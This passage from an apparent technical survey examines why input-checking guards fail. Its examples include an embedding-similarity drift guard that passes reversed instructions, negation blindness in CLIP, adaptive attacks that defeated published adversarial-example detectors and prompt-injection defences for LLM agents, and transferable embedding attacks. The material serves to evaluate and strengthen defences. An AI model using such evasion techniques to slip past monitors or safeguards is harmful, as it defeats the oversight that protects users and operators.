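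Reversed meaning is harder to detect in a long sentence, because one word has less effect on the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Negating the sentence lowered its similarity to the original to 0.98, while adding the words "very well" lowered it further, to 0.96.

### Separating wording from meaning

The reversals and paraphrases in these comparisons also differ in how many words they change, so the comparisons do not show that encoders ignore meaning. Frias therefore built a set of texts that varies meaning and the number of changed words separately. The set covers two tasks with ten original texts each, and every original has a variant of each type below. The examples illustrate the design with "Withhold the study drug" as the original.

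| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the trial drug" | "Do not give them the medicine being tested" |
| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug" | "Give them the medicine being tested" |

A naive test compares only the bottom-left cell with the top-right one. Frias ran it with nine encoder configurations on both tasks, and in 13 of the 18 cases the AUROC was exactly 0.000, meaning that every reversal was closer to the original than every paraphrase. The proper test compares the two rows within each column, so that wording is about equal. On this test, the same nine configurations had AUROCs of 0.440 to 0.815.

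The strongest two encoders did even better on the most important comparison, separating reversals from paraphrases when both keep most of the original words, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Good encoders therefore represent the difference between "withhold" and "administer", and the first premise, that bad inputs leave a trace, holds for them. The encoder in the deployed guard performed at chance on both tasks even with wording held equal, so both the wording and the encoder itself contributed to its failure.

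Frias first concluded that reversing a text's meaning moves its embedding less than restating it does. This was true in all 180 comparisons and was briefly a main result. But with wording held equal, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Even with a strong encoder, a single similarity threshold may not separate paraphrases from reversals. Suppose paraphrases score 0.97 and reversals 0.93 when the wording is similar, but 0.75 and 0.65 when it differs. A threshold of 0.95 works for the first group and 0.70 for the second, but no single value works for both. In Frias's data, the best threshold differed between the two groups by a median of 0.264. Across 90 settings (nine configurations, five thresholds taken from real software, and two tasks), the median balanced accuracy was 52.5% and the best was 70.0%.

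### Repairs that did not carry over

An obvious repair is to give the check a measure of how much the wording has changed. Frias used the two-by-two texts to fit a logistic regression on the cosine similarity and the Jaccard index, and predicted in advance that it would work. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the texts first used to study the guard, but 0.533 on texts from a separate source. In the first set, the faithful rewordings had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly below those of the altered instructions, so low overlap helped identify them. In the second set, their indices ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and low overlap no longer helped. The fourth premise, that a threshold set on old data works on new data, therefore fails here too.

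Replacing the guard's encoder with the one that did best in the audit gave 0.485 and 0.433. Frias also cites an earlier test of a natural language inference model, which reads two sentences together and judges whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second.

All these numbers come from small samples. The first set has only five faithful rewordings and the second has ten, so a different verdict on one of them shifts balanced accuracy by 10 or 5 percentage points, respectively. For the inference model, the 95% interval on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, which is compatible with a moderately useful check. The two-by-two set has ten pairs per cell, a single annotator labelled them, and one language model wrote the texts in the style of one project. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. That system's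 guard certainly failed completely, because no text in the test could reach its threshold, but the rates for other encoders and other kinds of writing could be quite different.

### Negation in CLIP

CLIP has the same weakness when it compares text with images. A search for "no dogs" tends to find dogs. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training cannot cure this, because no arrangement of unit vectors under cosine similarity can represent both objects and their negations. They ask three things of such a space. The text "not chair" should be less similar to "chair" than to other texts, a picture of a chair should be less similar to "not chair" than to other texts, and "not chair" and "not penguin" should be more similar to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are. The proof has four steps:

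1. Take M objects that exclude one another, such as a chair, a penguin and a lamp. If all pairs are equally unlike, the ideal arrangement spreads their vectors evenly, with a similarity of −1/(M − 1) between any two. For three objects that is −0.5.
2. "Not chair" should be far from the chair and close to everything else. Evenly spread vectors sum to zero, so the best position for it is exactly opposite the chair.
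3. The similarity between two negations is then the same as between the objects themselves:

$$(-x)\cdot(-y)=x\cdot y=-\frac{1}{M-1}$$

4. This breaks the third requirement. A picture of a lamp fits both "not chair" and "not penguin", so those two texts should be more similar than "chair" and "penguin".

The second step is too strong. The requirements are only that some similarities be higher than others, so positions other than the exact opposite can satisfy them, even though the exact opposite is best by one criterion. For example, let the chair be (1, 0, 0) and the penguin (−0.5, 0.87, 0), and reserve the third entry for negation, with "not chair" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not penguin" at (0.3, −0.52, 0.8). The chair's similarity to "not chair" is −0.6, lower than its similarity of −0.5 to the penguin, and the two negations have a similarity of 0.46. With these positions, all three requirements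 hold for single objects.

The text "not chair" cannot be very similar to every picture without a chair, because those pictures are far from one another. If a picture of a penguin and a picture of a lamp have a cosine similarity of −0.5, no vector can have a similarity above 0.5 with both. A negated text can therefore rank pictures without a chair above pictures with one, but it cannot match them all as strongly as a plain description would. A fixed similarity threshold may therefore not work well for both kinds of text.

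Real encoders seem to have something like that third entry. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found evidence of a negation direction in CLIP's embeddings and used it to steer searches. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that "not" moves the text embedding in a similar direction for different objects. That direction alone separated pictures without the object from pictures with it, with an AUROC of 0.70. Yet prompts like "a dog" and "no dog" ranked images in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across objects, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

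The embedding of a negated phrase can contain the negation, but too weakly to change which picture scores higher. Suppose the embedding of "no dog" is 0.9 times that of "dog" plus 0.3 times a negation part. A picture with a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and −0.05 to the negation part, for a score of 0.27 − 0.015 = 0.255. A picture without one has similarities of 0.15 and 0.05, for a score of 0.135 + 0.015 = 0.15. The negation part favours the picture without a dog, but the picture with one still scores much higher. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the negation part, the AUROC for single negations rose from 0.12 to about 0.66. Amplification did not help with "neither a dog nor a cat", because the negation part of that embedding was itself more similar to pictures with the objects.

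Further training did little to improve CLIP on this test. For queries of the form "no X", CLIP had an AUROC of 0.112, and five versions with further training, most of them trained to handle negation, had 0.093 to 0.190. Alshehri and colleagues got better results by handling negation outside the encoder. They compare the image with "dog", convert the similarity to a probability p, and use 1 − p as the score for "no dog", which gave an AUROC of 0.887. In their full method, a language model splits a query into objects and logical operators, frozen CLIP scores each object, and fixed rules combine the scores. This method chose the correct one of two captions in 85.5% of cases, compared with 58.3% for plain CLIP and 73.2% for the best retrained version. Its accuracy fell to 76.0% where CLIP was poor at recognising one of the objects.

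A4D, which checks images by comparing them with descriptions of damage, has no prompt such as "an image without noise". Instead, it treats low similarity to "An image with noise" as the sign of a clean image.

Kang and colleagues suggest another remedy: compare every word with every patch of the image and pass the resulting grid to a small network. This raised accuracy on a four-choice test of negation from 41.5% to 48.6%. But in the tests by Alshehri and colleagues, it made ordinary image search much worse. The right image was among the first five results for 34.6% of captions, down from 55.3%.

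### Training for negation and reading both texts

Text encoders can learn to react to negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder MPNet to pull each sentence towards its hedged versions and push it away from the negated ones. Training lowered the similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

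NevIR, a standard test, has pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one question for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%. An encoder that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first both times, so it scores below 25%.

| Model | Reads the texts | NevIR | General retrieval score |
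|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Separately | 8.1% | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet, trained on simpler negations | Separately | 18.1% | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet, trained by Truong and colleagues | Separately | 40.6% | 35.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Together | 74.0% | Not tested |
| Llama-3-8B with the same training data | Together | 78.1% | Not tested |

Training an encoder to detect reversed meaning makes it worse at ordinary search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders on negations and swapped roles, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Retrieval scores fell by 8% to 9% for the three small encoders and by 40% for the larger one, and the altered sentences became only partly separable from the originals.

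HedgeMPNet might even be a worse drift guard for weakened obligations, the changes that Frias's guard handled worst, because it is trained to treat "I will probably go" as a match for "I will go". Nobody seems to have tested it on these changes.

Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding entries that respond to negation. With 1,000 training examples, this raised average accuracy on a three-choice test of negations and antonyms from 59% to 75%. Weights learned from a different dataset with simpler negations raised accuracy by only about two points.

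Models that read both texts together can compare "withhold" directly with "administer", rather than first compressing each text into a single vector. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that only these models did reasonably well on both of its negation tests, and they still did worse than people. Language models released since then are probably closer to human performance.

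Comparing texts word by word can miss a reversed meaning. MaxSim, a common method, matches each word of one text to the most similar word in the other and adds up the similarities. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so nearly every word has a close match. Ralev and colleagues found that MaxSim scored such pairs almost as high as identical texts, while a small transformer they trained on the whole grid of word similarities rejected them much more reliably.

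Joint reading takes more computation. A cache with a million stored questions can embed each one once and compare a new question with all of them by simple arithmetic, while a joint model would have to run a million times for each new question. The usual compromise is to find a few candidates by cosine similarity and run the slower model only on those. A drift guard has just one pair to compare, so saving computation is a weak reason for it to rely on cosine similarity. The larger obstacle to joint reading is the limited evidence that it works, since the one joint model Frias reports on performed near chance on the separate set of instructions. Frias suggests trusting such a model only with the kinds of change it has been shown to catch.

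## Attackers who know the check

The reversed instructions in Frias's audit passed the drift guard, although nobody had written them to evade it. An attacker who knows how a check computes its score can search for inputs that pass. According to the third premise, this search should fail because any change that removes the trace also removes the effect of the attack.

### One gap is enough

Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that fool the protected model and stay within the allowed size of change. Ordinary tests measure the TPR on members of this set that an attack produced without regard to the check. An informed attacker needs only a single member that does not score above the threshold τ:

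$$\exists\,\hat x\in A(x):\ s(\hat x)\le\tau$$

Suppose an image has 1,000 manipulated versions and the check flags 999 of them. It will catch 99.9% of attackers who pick a version at random, but none who find the one it misses. A high detection rate against attackers who don't know about the check is therefore compatible with any rate against those who do, including zero.

### Ten detectors in 2017

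Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed within about a year. They considered three attackers. The first does not know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and how its owners trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

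Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, because the new tests used a stronger attack. One detector, a small network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of crude attacks. It caught 81% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%.

The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner measured the protection each detector added by the average size of the change an attacker needed, using the ℓ₂ norm, the straight-line distance between two images. A good detector should force attackers to make changes that people can see.

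| Detector | Images | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Kernel density of the features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Small network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The extra class flagged 98.5% of attacks by the unaware attacker, but the informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger. Kernel density had some effect on MNIST, where evading it required changes of around 3.8, just large enough for people to start noticing them. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against unaware attackers, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

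The detector based on randomised copies came closest to working. It switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction 30 times and flags the image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the first informed attack. A second attack, with a better objective, succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but the changes were still invisible.

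A detector based on principal components worked on MNIST because of a quirk in the data. The border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and attacked and clean images there did not differ in this respect.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. In one test, the attacker trained a copy of the extra-class detector on different data and attacked the copy. The altered images fooled the real system 98% of the time. The average change to the images was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on a classifier with no detector.

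Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on two collections of small images and concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. Their results leave open whether a better detector could find such a property.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against informed attackers. Hardly any papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether these tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences to cover different ideas, and reported on all thirteen. Some of these defences detect attacks, while others try to classify attacked inputs correctly.

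The new attacks defeated all thirteen defences. They reduced each system's accuracy well below the published figure, and in most cases to that of a comparable model without the defence. Twelve of the teams that built the defences accepted the result, and the other did not reply.

Nearly all of the original papers included tests against informed attackers, but the tests were usually weak. Some designers reused an attack built for a different defence. Others gave their attack an objective that could reach its best possible value without fooling the system, so even a perfect search would have proved little. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences.

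Many of the detectors were vulnerable to altered images whose features at some inner layer match those of an ordinary image from another class. A check that reads only that layer cannot distinguish the altered image from the ordinary one, a possibility introduced at the start with the altered photograph of a car.

Tramèr and colleagues' result shows that designers' failure to break their own check is weak evidence that nobody else can. They don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. The same pattern has since appeared in defences for AI agents. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) re-tested eight defences against instructions hidden in material an agent reads, and attackers who knew how the defences worked got past all eight. According to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, most defences for agents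 have still been tested only against fixed attacks.

### Every robust detector contains a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect repeated detection failures, beyond bad luck or the field's youth.

Treat the check and the protected model as one system f, which either returns a label or rejects the input, written ⊥. The system is robust on an image x with true label y, for changes up to size ε, if

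$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here d measures the distance between two images. The first condition excludes systems that reject everything. An ordinary classifier g cannot reject, so it is robust on x only if it returns y for every allowed change.

The theorem states that any such f can be turned into a classifier g that is robust to changes up to ε/2 on every image where f is robust to changes up to ε. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

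1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

To prove that this works, take an image x on which f is robust, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted input x′ first. But x′ cannot be far from x, by the triangle inequality:

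$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

Within that distance, f never gives a wrong label to an input it accepts, so the label of x′ is also y, and the classifier returns y in every case. The classifier also keeps the accuracy of f on clean images, because it returns f's label whenever f accepts the input.

Suppose a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images to changes of up to 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in each colour value. If an attacker changes each value by up to four levels, the new classifier searches up to four levels around the altered image, so everything it finds is within eight levels of the original. The classifier is therefore at least 90% accurate under any change of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier reached about 79% at that size without extra training data. Researchers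 would have disbelieved a claim of 90% for a classifier, but papers could make the equivalent claim for a detector without anyone noticing.

Nobody could run this classifier, because an exhaustive search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to nine levels within the search range.

### Error-correcting codes and the reverse direction

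The same reasoning underlies error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver can tell that an error occurred. If noise flips only one bit, the receiver can also correct the error, because a message such as 010 is closer to 000 than to 111. In the theorem, clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

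The theorem also has a converse, which turns a classifier g that is robust to changes up to ε/2 into a detector. The detector rejects an input if g gives a different label to any other input within ε/2 of it. If g is robust on a clean image x, all inputs within ε/2 of x share its label, so the detector accepts x.

If an attacker could move x by up to ε and get the detector to accept a wrong label, g would give that label to everything within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway between x and that image. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where g always returns the right label. This is a contradiction, so the detector is robust to changes up to ε. The argument requires that a halfway point exist, which is true for the usual measures of pixel change.

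This detector takes a lot of computing time and also raises many false alarms, because it rejects every clean image that g classifies correctly but not robustly. If g had a robust accuracy of 75%, the detector would fail on a quarter of clean images.

Defences with mathematically proven robustness closely match the factor of two between the perturbation sizes that detectors and classifiers can handle. Tramèr compared a classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 with a separately developed detector whose proven accuracy was 37% at 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Because these accuracies are proven, they do not depend on how hard anyone tried to attack the defences.

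### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem can be used to test whether a detector's claimed performance is believable. Papers usually report error rates for the check alone, so Tramèr converted them with a simple bound. If E is the protected model's error rate on clean images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\ \ge\ 1-\text{FPR}-(1-\text{TPR})-E$$

The bound is pessimistic because it adds up the three ways the system can fail on an image, so an image that fails in two ways counts twice. But it also relies on the published detection rates, which assumes that no attack could do better than those in the paper.

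Tramèr applied the bound to 14 detectors and compared each with the best classifier known at half the size of change. Four examples show the range:

| Detector | Images | Size of change ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ₂) | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ₂) | 67% | 54% |
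| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a better classifier than any known at the time. The margin was a few points in a couple of cases but usually very large. None of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. More likely, the detection rates would not hold up against a determined attacker, and several of the 12 detectors had already failed in the re-evaluations of 2017 and 2020.

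One detector was tested on MNIST against informed attackers who could change an image by a distance of up to 8.9, and the reported error rates imply a robust accuracy of 74%. That accuracy is impossible, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom can replace a 3 with an ordinary 5, so the attack used in the test must have been far from the best available.

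A detector can pass this comparison and still fail against attackers who know how it works. *The Odds Are Odd*, a statistical test published in 2019, passed because its claims implied nothing implausible, but it was one of the thirteen defences that researchers broke in 2020.

### The comparison in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model is 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255 and 93.60% accurate on clean images. The best ImageNet model reaches 62.12% under attack at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images. Both use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adjusts a classifier already trained on attacked images. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these were still its records in July 2026.

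Some older detection claims still imply more robust classifiers than anyone has built. The results for Mahalanobis distance imply a classifier with 81% accuracy against perturbations of size 10/255, but the best current classifier reaches only 75.28% against smaller perturbations of 8/255.

For a recent claim, take the check that compares an image with 70 prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported a TPR of 92.85% at an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 0.04, or about 10/255. The two error rates add up to 12.15%, which implies a classifier with this accuracy at about 5/255:

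$$1-0.05-0.0715-E=0.8785-E$$

If CLIP, the protected model, misclassified 10% of clean images, the implied accuracy would be about 78%. RobustBench does not test CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation size of 5/255, but its best model's accuracy at that size must be between 75.28% and 93.60%. The claim would therefore no longer be surprising by this standard.

Even so, the detector did much worse when attackers took it into account, a weakness that this comparison does not expose.

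The comparison is more demanding on ImageNet. If the protected model has 85% accuracy on clean images, the same two error rates at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 73% accuracy at 4/255, well above the record of 62.12%.

Papers that report only AUROC are harder to assess. Krakover and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.936 for A4D against the Square attack on one classifier. Depending on how the scores are distributed, the false positive and false negative rates at the best threshold could add up to as much as 36%.

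In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% as model size and data grow. They estimate that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some attacks within the perturbation limit change what the picture shows. If they are right, a reported detector accuracy above 90% at twice that limit is higher than any classifier or person could achieve.

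### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only changes whose size obeys the triangle inequality. It does not cover an attacker who may place a sticker over one small patch of an image, because two such changes in a row can cover opposite corners, which no single small patch can do. The theorem is also of little use for a genuine photograph with a false caption, because nobody has altered the picture.

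The theorem casts less doubt on checks that compare sources than on checks of a single image. If distance is the number of sources an attacker has forged, then a check that detects one forged source yields a classifier that can withstand half a forged source, which means none, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt the check. Similarly, a code can detect one error without being able to correct it, and the odd-one-out network needed a third source to identify the wrong one.

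A check on a single image that fails against small changes also fails against an attacker who can make large ones, because that attacker can make small changes too. The restriction to small changes therefore offers little reassurance for such a check. The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2020 do not depend on the theorem.

A more serious objection is that the classifier in the proof is too slow to be practical, so fast, robust detectors might exist even if fast, robust classifiers do not. Tramèr acknowledges that nothing rules this out. He replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Standard training on attacked images already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, but this robustness is hard to carry over to new images. The classifier in the proof needs no data beyond what the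 detector learned from, so it would be a remarkable discovery even though it is slow.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that detection must fail. Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy by three points, to 74%, partly by using computing time more efficiently in training. The classifier in the proof instead uses its extra time on a search after training, and there is no comparable evidence that such a search would help.

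### Making attacks more expensive

A check that informed attackers can beat may still be worth having if it makes their work harder. There is some evidence that it can. Attackers on CIFAR-10 had to make changes five times larger to beat the 2017 randomised detector, and attackers targeting the robot's predictions had to do less damage to avoid detection.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, try to exploit this. Most attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the altered image just across the boundary between two classes, where another tiny change can push it back. Their check therefore attacks every incoming image and flags those for which the model's answer changes quickly. On CIFAR-10, the estimated smallest change needed to alter the model's answer averaged 0.385 for clean images and 0.0005 for images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Images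 altered by the crude one-step attack averaged 0.274, which makes them much harder to tell from clean ones.

An informed attacker can push the image further across the boundary, but only by changing it more. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second detector, meant to catch large changes, and used a protected model trained on attacked images. With both detectors and this model in place, the success rate of their informed attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0%. The design is sensible because avoiding one detector makes the image easier for the other to catch. But Zhao and colleagues ran these attacks themselves, and most of the thirteen defences of 2020 had also passed their designers' tests. Independent researchers should try to break the defence, especially since the reported rate is exactly 0%.

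Informed attacks may also become easier. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could automate them. The best agent defeated 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. The test used models from early 2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since. Once someone publishes a working attack, others need little skill to reuse it.

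Some attackers run a standard attack without modification, so a check that stops them has some value. Its operator should expect it to work like a spam filter, which blocks most spam but needs constant updating, and should not rely on it where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

### What a sound evaluation must report

Readers need to know what the attackers in a test knew and what they were allowed to change. A paper can include results against unaware attackers if it labels them properly. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a defence for image classifiers and reports 68.25% accuracy against unaware attackers at a perturbation limit of 8/255. It calls this figure an upper bound on robustness and refers readers to a stricter test.

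Designers should fix the detection threshold before measuring error rates. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* follows good practice by using a preset threshold and reporting separate results for images like those used to build the check, images from other collections, and attacks not used to build it.

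The most informative single number is the robust accuracy with detection from the theorem. It counts an image as a success only if the system classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. It also allows the detector to be compared with the best classifier tested against changes half as large. Few papers report it, and an average over attacks is no substitute because it can understate how often an attacker succeeds. If one attack succeeds on 10 of 100 images and another succeeds on 10 different ones, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 20 images.

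Designers also have to show that their informed attack was strong. A simple test is to raise the allowed size of change until an attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If the attack still fails at that point, as it did with the MNIST detector tested with changes of up to 8.9, the attack is too weak. Tests should also include harder images than MNIST, because features of MNIST images such as the empty border can make results misleading.

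Finally, outsiders need the code, because the most convincing evidence for a check is that other people have tried to break it and failed. The designers of seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors before testing them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was public or available on request.

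## Weaknesses in the encoder itself

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the model it protects. If the two share an encoder, one change to the input may be enough. Sharing is tempting because training an encoder is expensive and a public one such as CLIP can supply embeddings to many models, but attackers can also download a public encoder.

### Shared and separate encoders

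Suppose a protected model and a check both take their input from the same frozen encoder, and an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until its embedding is identical to that of an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign. The protected model then classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the check gives it the same score as the ordinary photograph. Keeping the check secret doesn't help, because the attacker needs to know only the encoder. Real attacks match embeddings only approximately, and many move an embedding much further than they need to, so checks on a shared encoder often work against attackers who don't try to evade them.

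A check with its own encoder F is harder to fool this way, because F may still place the altered photograph among stop signs. A4D uses CLIP as a separate encoder to check images meant for other classifiers, whereas the check with 70 prompts uses the same CLIP model that it protects. However, an attack on the protected model may leave only a faint trace in a separate encoder, because it has to move E's embedding but doesn't have to move F's.

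Attacks can also transfer, meaning that a change designed to fool E fools F as well. Encoders trained on similar data in similar ways tend to rely on similar patterns, and some encoders with different names began as copies of the same network. An attacker can even search for one change that fools several encoders at once. As with physical sensors, agreement between encoders is good evidence only if their errors are independent.

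### Matching an image to any text

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked encoders that place images, sounds and text in one embedding space. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with random labels and altered each photograph to make its embedding match the false label, keeping the changes slight enough that a person would still see the original subject.

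In ImageBind, one of these encoders, a photograph's similarity averaged 0.29 to its correct label and 0.09 to a random label. Changes of at most 1/255 per pixel raised the similarity to the random label to 0.57, and changes of at most 16/255 raised it to 0.96. When the limit was 4/255 or higher, ImageBind classified every photograph as the random label. Attacks on sounds worked almost as well.

A check that compares pictures with captions would therefore rate these forged pairs as far more consistent than true ones. An operator could add a second threshold for pairs that match suspiciously well, as *Picket* discarded table rows that were too easy to predict. But an attacker can stop before the match becomes suspicious. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only ImageBind's outputs and stopped once the false label ranked first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average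 similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of a true pair.

The table shows how well illusions transfer between encoders, measured by how often an illusion made with one encoder produced the attacker's label when tested on another. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP.

| Illusions made with | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
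| OpenCLIP, transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The pattern matches the version of CLIP that each encoder builds on, which is a transformer for ImageBind and a ResNet-50 for AudioCLIP. A check based on OpenCLIP's transformer would add little protection to ImageBind. A check based on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 would probably resist illusions made for ImageBind alone, but not those made with both OpenCLIP encoders.

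Further training can stop illusions from transferring between encoders. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the finished version. Only 3% of the illusions transferred directly to Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose design is secret. Starting from those illusions and querying Titan about 18,000 times per image, at a cost of about a dollar, raised the success rate to 42%.

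Zhang and colleagues also tested a check that compares an image's embedding with those of six kinds of altered copy, including compressed, blurred and flipped ones. In ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for illusions. They then made illusions designed to survive JPEG compression, which averaged 0.78. They concluded that these illusions defeat the check because their scores overlap with those of clean images.

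Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. With compression as the only alteration, the similarity was 0.88 ± 0.04 for clean images and 0.73 ± 0.08 for the adapted illusions. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the check would still have an AUROC of about 0.95 and catch roughly 85% of the adapted illusions at an FPR of 5%. The adapted illusions were also less effective, fooling ImageBind 72% of the time without compression. However, the attackers only tried to make the illusions survive compression, and attackers who optimised the check's own score would probably evade it more often.

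Two related attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, make chatbots that accept images describe things that are not in the picture. M-Attack had reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on LLaVA, an open model that uses a CLIP image encoder. LLaVA's captions for the attacked photographs scored 21 and 19 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where its captions for the unaltered photographs score 100.

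### One perturbation for many models

An illusion is made for one image and one target. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called AdvEncoder, which instead produces a single pattern that disrupts many models when added to almost any image. The attacker needs the public encoder and some unrelated images, but no knowledge of the models other people have built on the encoder.

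The researchers attacked encoders trained by 14 methods, each on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and built classifiers on them for four image datasets, including one of traffic signs. With changes of up to 10/255 per pixel, the average success rate was between 61% and 88%, depending on the encoder, and rates in individual tests ranged from 30% to 97%. A visible patch covering 3% of the image raised the averages to between 78% and 95%. The attack still worked after the researchers retrained the whole encoder for a new task.

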